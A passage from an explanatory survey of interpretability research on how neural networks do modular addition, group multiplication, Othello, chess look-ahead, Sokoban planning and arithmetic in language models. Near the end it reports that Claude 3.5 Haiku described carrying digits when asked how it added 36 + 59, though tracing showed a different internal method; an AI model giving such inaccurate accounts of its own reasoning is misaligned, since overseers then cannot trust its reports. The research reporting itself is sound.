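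The factor in front is the pizza weakness again, this time squared. After the noise cancels, it splits the useful wave into three parts:

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c)).

So each frequency also gives some support to the wrong answers 2a and 2b. When the network adds up all the possible frequencies, the waves cancel everywhere except at their peaks, and the total score is proportional to

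−1 + (P/2)·[c = a + b] + (P/4)·[c = 2a] + (P/4)·[c = 2b],

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5 with a modulus of 23, the right answer 8 scores 10.5. The answers 6 and 10 score 4.75, and all the others score −1. The false peaks never disappear, but they are always lower than the true one, and larger parameters widen the gap. He and colleagues prove that such a network is right on every input and can give the right answer a probability as close to 1 as we like.

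The proof assumes an idealised network in which every frequency has the same number of neurons, all equally strong, with balanced phases. It also assumes that the neurons square their inputs, whereas the trained ones replaced negative totals with zero. This last difference seems to matter little, since accuracy stayed at 100% when the researchers swapped in squaring after training. Accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly chance, when they used functions such as x³ that lack the relevant symmetry.

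The need for every frequency is a bigger limitation, because Nanda and colleagues' network used 5 out of 56. McCracken and colleagues cover this case with a different theorem, which shows that if the frequencies are chosen at random, the number needed for a clear gap between right and wrong answers grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The numbers of frequencies they counted in trained networks followed this pattern closely.

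He and colleagues also explain why each neuron ends up with one frequency. A neuron starts with a weak random mixture of all of them. While the parameters are small, each frequency grows independently, and it grows faster if it is already strong and if its output phase is close to twice its input phase. The frequency with the best start therefore outgrows the others until it dominates the neuron. Their proof covers only the early part of training on the complete set of sums, so it doesn't by itself explain grokking, which requires some sums to be missing from the training set.

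### A vote or an algorithm?

He and colleagues describe this process as "majority voting", which makes it sound like a bag of heuristics. Each neuron is unreliable alone, and the network adds up their contributions, so no single neuron determines the answer.

In an ordinary vote, errors cancel because they are roughly independent, so a larger jury is more reliable but can still be wrong. In the idealised network, the phases are arranged so that the errors cancel exactly. One short formula also describes every neuron, given its frequency and phase, and the same formula works for any other odd prime modulus. By the test of uniformity described earlier, this is an algorithm carried out in parallel. A trained network only approximates it, but can still be right on every input because the true peak is far enough above the false ones to tolerate small errors.

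If the phases were unbalanced or some frequencies were missing, the same neurons could implement a heuristic that fails on certain pairs. Zhong and colleagues saw this when they cut a pizza network down to one circle.

### Rival readings of the same networks

Even with complete access to a tiny network, researchers can disagree about what it does. The best example concerns permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. Given two of them, the network must name the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call this operation multiplication in a group, and modular addition is another example of it.

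In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks solve this task with matrices, which are grids of numbers. Standard methods assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the approach is the same as the clock method. In the network they studied most closely, scores based on two sets of these matrices explained 84.8% of the variance, and using only these scores reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the part of the activations that matched the matrix product for the larger set ruined performance.

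Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion. They found that nearly all neurons sort permutations into sets, for example by which object ends up in a certain position. Such a neuron can rule out that object 1 ends up in position 5, and enough facts of this kind identify the permutation. When they removed every neuron that didn't fit the pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple case that tracks whether a permutation is odd or even. They also showed that most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted theirs.

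Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the network uses a small set of points that the matrices only swap with one another, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Neurons that use these points necessarily show both of the earlier patterns.

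Wu and colleagues checked the accounts by trying to turn them into compact proofs of accuracy for 100 trained networks. Proofs based on Stander and colleagues' account gave no guarantee for any of them. Proofs based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input, but gave no guarantee for about half. Many of the networks without a guarantee turned out not to match the account, so Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

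They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the sorting account could not describe, and the effects were in the same direction. The results of an intervention can therefore fit a wrong explanation. This is a warning for work on larger models, where researchers usually can't test every input or draw on a mathematical theory of the task.

According to every account in the dispute, the networks use the structure of permutations instead of a stored list of answers. In this case it was easier to establish that the networks had learned a general method than to identify which one.

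### What clock addition leaves out

Modular addition is about as favourable a case as researchers could choose. Every input has an exact answer, and with a modulus of 113 there are only 12,769 inputs. A complete lookup table would easily fit in memory, so evidence for an algorithm has to come from the network's internals. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to collect that evidence, and they point out that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks.

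The network's training was also unusual, with thousands of passes through almost a third of all possible inputs under strong weight decay. A language model trains on a tiny fraction of the sums people could ask about, along with everything else in its data. Language models contain circular representations of numbers, but this doesn't show that they use them in the same way as the small network or as consistently.

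The method works only for the numbers in the training data. Chughtai and colleagues describe the networks' first step as a memorised lookup table, because each network stores a separate position for each number. A table of 113 positions and a rule for combining them is a large improvement on a table of 12,769 answers. But the network has no position for 113 itself, and unlike the pupil who adapts column addition to base eight, it couldn't adjust to a modulus of 114 without new positions for nearly every number.

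The network can't answer any other question about numbers either. It can't compare 50 with 40, and it gives 60 + 60 as 7 rather than 120. Its training data don't determine which token stands for 1. Doubling every number turns 3 + 5 = 8 into 6 + 10 = 16, which is also correct, and every other sum modulo 113 stays correct too. The complete addition table is therefore the same whether a token means 1 or 2. Multiplying by any number from 1 to 112 also keeps every sum correct, so any token except the one for zero could stand for 1.

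## Networks that play board games

Each move in a board game changes the position and can change which moves are legal, so a network has a changing state to track, unlike in modular addition, where each problem is independent. Researchers have used Othello to study how a network works out the current position, and chess to study whether a network also looks ahead to possible future positions.

### A board reconstructed from lists of moves

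In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, to continue lists of moves from 20 million Othello games of random legal play. The network received each move as one of 60 tokens, each standing for a square such as "A4". Its input did not show that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours. Even so, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

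To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes, which were themselves small neural networks, were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Simpler linear probes were wrong on more than 20%.

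To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed its activity until the probe's output showed a different colour for one square. They then compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board. The choices contained 0.12 mistakes per position on average, against 2.68 for the same boards when the researchers left the activity alone. The edits worked just as well for positions that can't occur in a real game. The network therefore has a world model, in the sense that it uses an internal representation of the board to predict legal moves.

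### A simpler code for the board

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents a disc as "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and as "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a single linear probe for black can't identify it reliably on both. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty. The researchers could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding the direction from one of these probes to its activity, which left only 0.10 mistakes per position.

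Part of a probe's score may come from information obvious from the list of moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well the board can be predicted from who placed each disc, ignoring all changes of colour. This prediction is about 80% accurate, so the linear probe for black and white gives no evidence that the network tracks more than who placed each disc. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap between this simple prediction and a perfect score, which is good evidence that the network tracks changes of colour.

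The code may also be more orderly than a list of separate directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that combines one vector for the square with another for its contents. It reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters as the ordinary linear probes, and edits based on it changed the network's moves as expected. The new probe used 104 directions and the ordinary probes used 192, or three per square. But two per square are enough to choose between three labels, so the fairer comparison is with 128.

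Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on all the random games, every model's top predicted move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. After only 2,000 games, the rate was between 34% and 77%, so the ability depends on a lot of training. With that little data, models pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than models trained from scratch.

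Yuan and Søgaard also found that a simple mapping could match the final-layer activity of one model to another's with up to 99% accuracy. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. That seems doubtful, because the models predict the next move directly from the final layer. Two models that predict the same legal moves should have similar activity there, whether or not they represent the discs.

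### Why eight layers can't replay sixty moves

The obvious way to work out the board is to replay the game from the four central discs, updating the board after every move. But which discs a move flips depends on the colours before that move, and these depend on all the earlier flips.

A transformer processes all the moves in parallel, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. If the board after move 20 is complete at layer 5, the board after move 21 can't be ready until layer 6, and the board after move 22 can't be ready until layer 7. The network soon runs out of layers. Nanda and colleagues point out that replaying a whole game this way would take 60 layers.

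Merging 60 moves in pairs, as in the shallow solutions of Liu and colleagues, would take only about six rounds. But the effect of a pair of moves depends on the rest of the board, so a general method of this kind would have to represent each pair's effect on an enormous number of positions. Rules that work from partial information may therefore be close to the best this design allows, though nobody has proved this.

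### Local rules that correct one another

One easy part of the job is telling filled squares from empty ones. A square stays filled once somebody has played there, so the network only has to check whether the square's name appears in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer pass on this information. Immediately after these heads, a linear probe can make the distinction with 98.9% accuracy.

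Working out whose disc is on a square is harder. In 2024, a group of researchers traced some of the rules that OthelloGPT uses for this, and Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, later built on their work. One neuron near the start of the network follows this rule:

*If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".*

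The four squares run in a straight line from the edge of the board to the centre. The last move must have trapped at least one disc. If B4 and C4 are filled, the trapped discs may well be on this line. If so, they now belong to the player who made the move, which makes them "yours" to the player about to move.

The rule gives the wrong answer when B4 or C4 is still "mine". For example, the move to A4 might have trapped a disc on a diagonal, while the discs on B4, C4, D4 and E4 all belong to the player about to move and F4 is empty. Nothing on this line changes colour, but the neuron still pushes the network's prediction for three squares in the wrong direction. It then takes more layers than usual for other contributions to outweigh the mistake and get B4 and C4 right.

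The researchers saw signs of this process across many games. The network's estimate for a square often rose and fell from layer to layer, as it would if the network were adding up many unreliable rules. Some neurons responded mostly to the number of moves played, which helps predict which moves are legal because edge and corner squares are rarely legal early in a game.

They concluded that the network probably computes the board with a bag of independent heuristics. This was their best guess in an interim report, and they said they couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm.

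### From the board to the legal moves

Once the network has computed the state of the board, it has to find the legal moves. A move to an empty square is legal if, in some direction, the square is followed by one or more of the opponent's discs and then by one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns on the board.

The 2024 study found 610 neurons that each detected a group of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99 on 60,000 positions. A score that high means the neuron missed very few cases and raised very few false alarms. In layers 4 to 6, neurons that each dealt with a single move covered 75.2% of the patterns at this threshold. Including all neurons and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised the share to 90.6%.

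To test whether the network uses these neurons, the researchers switched them off one at a time. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the neuron's move by 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves. In the last layer, it raised the probability by 15% on average, so neurons there normally make legal moves less likely. The researchers suggest that this evens out the probabilities, since every legal move is equally likely in random games.

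The patterns are local, but they aren't heuristics, because each one guarantees that the move is legal if the board is right. A single instruction generates them all: pick a square and a direction, then require one or more opposing discs followed by one of your own. This gives 1,036 patterns on an 8-by-8 board, including 76 for the central squares, where nobody can play. By the test of uniformity, a complete set of these patterns would be an algorithm, much like the fast adder's six checks for carries.

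It is much less clear that a single instruction generates the rules for working out the colours. If it does, the rule for A4 should have counterparts along the other edges, because the board looks the same after a quarter turn. Researchers could look for these counterparts, and if they found them throughout the network, "bag of heuristics" would be a misleading name.

### How much do the rules explain?

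Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict its activity from the contents of the squares, the last move and the discs that had just changed colour. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

The network's legal-move accuracy stayed high when the researchers replaced these rule-following neurons with their trees, but dropped sharply when they removed the neurons. In another test, they switched off only the neurons that matched a particular pattern. For squares outside the central 4-by-4 area, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern did.

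The rules clearly matter, but they leave a lot unexplained. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 didn't fit a tree well, and in most positions the targeted move kept more than a tenth of its probability. The trees were limited to four tests in a row, so they may have missed rules about long lines of discs. Singh and colleagues also mention work by Maar, who found circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next. They describe these circuits as explicitly not rule-based, which is some evidence against the view that separate local rules explain everything the network does.

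The network also seems to have more than one way to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found positions, from about the middle of the game onward, in which the network correctly worked out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the board. When few squares are empty, most of them may be legal, so a cruder rule could be enough. Editing the network's internal representation of the board late in the game still changed its choices to fit the edited board, which suggests that it uses both the board and a cruder rule.

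### An accurate world model built by heuristics

OthelloGPT seems to have a world model and also to use a bag of heuristics, though people often treat these as competing descriptions of a network. It represents the board accurately and uses that representation to choose moves, but it probably works out much of the board with rules that are often wrong on their own. Finding a world model in a network establishes what the network represents, but separate experiments are needed to find out how it computes that representation.

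How the network works out the board matters because the representation can be wrong. At 99.6% accuracy per square, about 23% of boards would contain at least one error if errors were independent. The network's top choice of move can still be legal, since most errors don't affect it. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) used a stricter measure, the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves. This rose during the game and reached 7.1% by move 58, whereas a short program that replays the game would never make an illegal move.

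The training data also matter. When Li and colleagues trained the same design on about 140,000 championship games, its top choice was illegal 5.2% of the time, and the best probes were wrong on 9.4% of squares. This is the network that scored zero on the compression test described earlier. The championship data contained far fewer games, so strategic play may not be the only reason for these results.

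### Does a chess network look ahead?

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The program tries out possible continuations, and the network suggests which ones to try. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone to find out whether it considers future moves or only recognises promising features of the position. The network chooses a move in a single pass and still has a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess. It receives the current board as input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the position as OthelloGPT does.

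The researchers needed positions where simple pattern recognition was unlikely to be enough. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They removed every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, and then every puzzle that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

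If Leela looks ahead in this puzzle, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. Leela processes the 64 squares as separate tokens, so the researchers could test this by patching activations one square at a time. They took the replacement activations from a version of each puzzle with a slight alteration that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network.

Patching squares that matter only for later moves had a large effect on the network's choice of first move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the altered position lowered them by 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

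The researchers also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. When they blocked this one connection, out of 4,096 in the head, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the "rook heads" from using information about the rook's new square. Such interventions had a similarly large effect in 60% of the puzzles with longer continuations.

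A probe predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. The probe received the first move's square, so it didn't have to find the whole combination.

Together these results are strong evidence that Leela represents some future moves and uses them. They are much weaker evidence of how often it does so, because the puzzles were chosen to make looking ahead likely. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also didn't test whether Leela compares several continuations, and they couldn't describe the procedure that finds the future move. Leela might find it partly by recognising a familiar combination, which would make a heuristic part of the look-ahead.

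### Longer lines and different positions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching showed that squares for these later moves can affect Leela's choice. Probes could also predict them, but accuracy was low for the seventh move, which seems to be near the limit.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. When he disrupted the squares that mattered for one line, Leela often switched to the other. This suggests that Leela considers more than one continuation, which the earlier study had left open.

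The mechanism varied a lot between types of puzzle. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found was very important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, but much less so otherwise. In some types, no single head had a strong effect. A general search procedure would treat all these cases alike, so Leela may have several partial methods instead. However, a method spread over many heads would be harder to detect by patching one head at a time.

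### Solutions that Leela finds and then drops

A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, which they call "forgotten", an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. Using nearly the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved.

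With 15 layers, some intermediate answers could be right by luck, so the researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The future squares still had unusually large effects, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The network still seemed to be looking ahead, so something else must have changed the answer.

The winning move was part of a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela usually replaced it with a quiet move. The preferred moves became safer across the later layers. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activity near the end of the network so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it failed 129 puzzles that it had solved before.

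The preference for safe moves works like a heuristic that is usually right. When moves are taken from the next-to-last layer, the network's rating is about 600 points lower than with the final output, so the last layer improves play much more than it harms it. Puzzles are unusual because their solutions often look reckless. Like the rings that defeated KataGo, they expose a weakness that rarely shows in ordinary games.

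Sandmann and colleagues describe this as a heuristic overriding an algorithm. There is good evidence that a heuristic overrides Leela's look-ahead, but nobody has shown that the look-ahead is an algorithm in the sense of being correct on every position. Even so, the result is a clear example of a network carrying out a useful procedure that doesn't determine its answer.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fault in a newer version of Leela. Lin and colleagues broke the network's computation down into simpler features, such as "squares this knight can reach", and traced how these contributed to each possible move. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the mistake to features that gave too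 much weight to defending with another pawn. This diagnosis covers a single position, but it fits the idea that caution can outweigh a winning attack.

### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse and onto marked squares. Planning matters because the player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planner or model of the game.

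Researchers used probes to find concepts that a planner would need, then followed how plans formed in the network's activity. Altering a plan changed the network's behaviour. The plans appeared during training at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computation before acting. A fixed set of reactions to the current position would gain little from extra computation, so this supports the idea that the network was planning.

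The procedure resembled a search that works forward from the start and backward from the goal, exploring several routes in parallel. This is closer to a recognisable algorithm than anything researchers have described in OthelloGPT or Leela. The network's recurrent design may help explain the difference, because it lets the network apply the same steps repeatedly to improve a plan. OthelloGPT and Leela have to choose a move after one pass through a fixed number of layers.

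## How language models do arithmetic

A language model that completes "226 - 68 =" with a single token has only one pass through its layers to find the answer. Subtraction has a well-known exact algorithm, so researchers can compare the model's method with it. Several groups have tried to identify the methods that models of similar size use. Their conclusions seem to contradict one another, since one group describes a bag of heuristics and another describes trigonometry.

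### Following "226 - 68 =" through Llama 3

Nikankin and colleagues studied four language models, mainly the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. This model has a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the prompt is four tokens and the answer, 158, is a single token. As in the small networks, each token is a separate symbol, so the model has to learn from its training data that 226 ends in 6.

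To find the components that matter, the researchers patched in activations from unrelated prompts such as "21 + 17 =". The circuit they found works in three stages:

1. The first MLP adds information about each number. Some of its neurons respond to numbers above 100, for example, and others to numbers that end in 8.
2. A few attention heads copy this information to the position of the equals sign. One copies the 226, one the minus sign and one the 68.
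3. MLPs in the second half of the network combine the copies and raise the scores of possible answers. A probe can read the answer accurately only from about layer 16 of 32.

Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20.

The researchers then replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity. They measured the right answer's score as a fraction of the highest score that any answer received, written NL below, and calculated the circuit's "faithfulness":

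F = [NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)] / [NL(whole model) − NL(nothing)],

where "nothing" means that every component has its average activity. F was 0.96 on average over the four operations. This doesn't mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of answers right, because a right answer with 96% of the top score still loses to another answer. It does mean that components outside the circuit make little difference on these prompts.

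### Neurons that each favour some answers

Each MLP in this model has about 14,000 neurons, and 200 per layer were enough to keep faithfulness high, for a total of 3,200 neurons per operation over the 16 later layers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each one responded to every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the result has a certain digit in a certain place, when a number leaves a certain remainder after division, or when the two numbers are equal.

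Rules of this kind can single out 158 together, though none does so alone. Suppose that some neurons boost the scores of results from 150 to 180, others boost results with a 5 in the tens place, and others boost results that end in 8. Only 158 fits all three rules, so it gets the highest total score.

A program compared the neurons with a long list of possible rules and matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule. Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether the neurons matched to a rule help the model answer prompts that fit it. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on prompts that fit the rule, and by less on other prompts. In another test, they switched off a different set of neurons for each prompt, chosen only from those matched to rules that the prompt's numbers and answer satisfied. This lowered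 accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons matched to unrelated rules.

These tests are good evidence that the neurons matter and that the labels are informative, but they don't show how a neuron comes to respond to the right prompts. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 already depends on a rough subtraction, so its label leaves part of the calculation unexplained.

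### What goes wrong, and when the rules appear

The 8-billion-parameter model got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right for numbers up to 300. To find out why it fails on the rest, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts it got right with 50 it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, although the researchers had suspected they would have too few. On those prompts, the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer, because some failed to respond when they should have or supported that answer only weakly. This is only a partial diagnosis, because both the difference and the sample were small.

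The researchers also examined public training snapshots of Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually. In each snapshot, neurons that would keep their heuristics until the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristics contributed. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so there was no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

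Pythia also showed no sign of switching to an algorithm later in training, unlike the small networks that grokked modular addition. But even at the end of training it got only 30% of these additions and 4% of the subtractions right, so the snapshots can't show whether a better-trained model would eventually replace its heuristics.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They started with how the models arrange the numbers in activation space, rather than with neurons.

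The arrangement resembles a helix, the shape of a spring. On a spring with ten numbers per turn, 3, 13 and 23 are directly above one another, so the position around the spring gives the last digit and the height gives the rough size. The models' version has one straight direction for size and four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. It describes a number a with nine quantities:

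a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

To test whether GPT-J uses this arrangement, they ran the model on a sum and replaced the first number's activation with a reconstruction of a different number's activation. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the answer that is correct with the new number. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

| What they inserted | Rise in score |
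|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the straight direction | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix worked better than a general-purpose summary of the same size, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. So the model's addition depends on the helical arrangement. The helix did worse than the general summary on three other tasks, including whole-number division by 5, so the models probably also represent numbers in ways the helix leaves out.

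Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating these circles, much like the small networks that add on a clock face. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the possible answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how the MLPs get from two helices to the helix for the sum. They suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the small networks, but they could not isolate that calculation. This is the central step, so the evidence for the addition itself is much weaker than the evidence for its inputs and output. The sum's helix also explained less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 than of the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method, partly because some of the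 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found look different from those in GPT-J.

### Mistakes of exactly ten

GPT-J got 19.5% of the sums wrong. When its wrong answer was a number, it was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the units digits added up to more than 10, which suggests that a failure to carry didn't cause them. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore looked for the fault in the step from the sum's helix to the answer.

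The circles make mistakes of 10 likely. Suppose, for simplicity, that each circle contributes equally to a candidate's score and we ignore the straight direction:

| Distance from the right answer | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
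| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

An answer that is off by 1 scores far below the right one, but an answer that is off by 10 scores nearly as high, so a little noise could make it the top-scoring answer. An answer that is off by 100 scores the same as the right one, and only the information about size can rule it out.

The circles still seem to work better for addition than a straight line alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representation of the numbers and added positions along it. The line fitted closely (R² = 0.997), but this method gave the right answer to fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% of them right.

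### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. The researchers trained a second network to break the model's activity down into features, then traced which features contributed to an answer. For 36 + 59 they found two paths that run in parallel:

- One path estimates the size. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
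- The other finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.

The path that estimates the sum gives about 92, and the path that computes the last digit gives 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The last-digit path works like a small lookup table of single-digit sums, which the school method also uses. But neither path carries a 1 from the units to the tens.

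Combining the paths in this way gives the exact sum as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from it. If the estimate were 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is off by 10. Being off by 10 is also GPT-J's most common mistake, though nobody has shown that the two models use the same procedure. The method gets harder to use on longer numbers, because an estimate within 5 has to be proportionally much more precise for a sum of about 100,000 than for a sum of about 100.

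When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced how it produced 95 in this longer conversation, and found the same kinds of features as before. The model had probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe the school method, but it learned to add through a separate process, which gave it a different method. A tester who used its explanation to shorten a test, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest, would have relied on the wrong procedure.

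The last-digit feature was also active in text that contained no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, because each volume's year is 1959 plus its number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A rule memorised only for prompts like "36+59=" would not have affected the predicted year.

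### The same neurons for months and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reuse more systematically in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as which month is six months after August. Llama first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle and could in principle go six steps round that circle from August to February.

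The researchers showed this by patching between tasks. When they inserted activity from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they inserted activity from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. It gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114, which the circles represent in the same way as the right answer. Questions with the same month as their answer, such as those with sums of 3 and 15, produced different numbers, so the model had not yet converted the sum to a month.

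Most of the addition happens in the MLP of layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons (0.2% of the layer's neurons) whose output strongly affects the part of the activity that represents the sum.

| Change to the MLP in layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Switch off the 28 neurons | 24% |
| Switch off all the other neurons | 86% |

The other layers were intact in all these tests, so the 28 neurons can't add on their own. But they clearly account for most of this layer's contribution to addition. Of the 28, 16 were also important for problems about months and 15 for problems about weekdays. The 28 also included nearly all the neurons that were important for problems about hours.

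The neurons form groups that respond to sums in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each group affects the circle with the same period. For example, when the question is about hours, one neuron in the group for 5 multiplies two signals. One signal is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The neuron therefore responds to "six hours after 15:00". Each neuron in a group pushes in its own direction on the circle, and together they point to the sum. This partly fills the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left, though in a different model from GPT-J.

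### Why reuse matters

The model uses the same neurons for questions about months, weekdays and sums. This is strong evidence against the view that its arithmetic is a set of unrelated rules, each learned for a particular kind of text, because we would then expect separate rules for each of the three. The model could easily have memorised the calendar answers instead, since there are only 144 questions about moving forward by 1 to 12 months and 49 about moving forward by 1 to 7 days.

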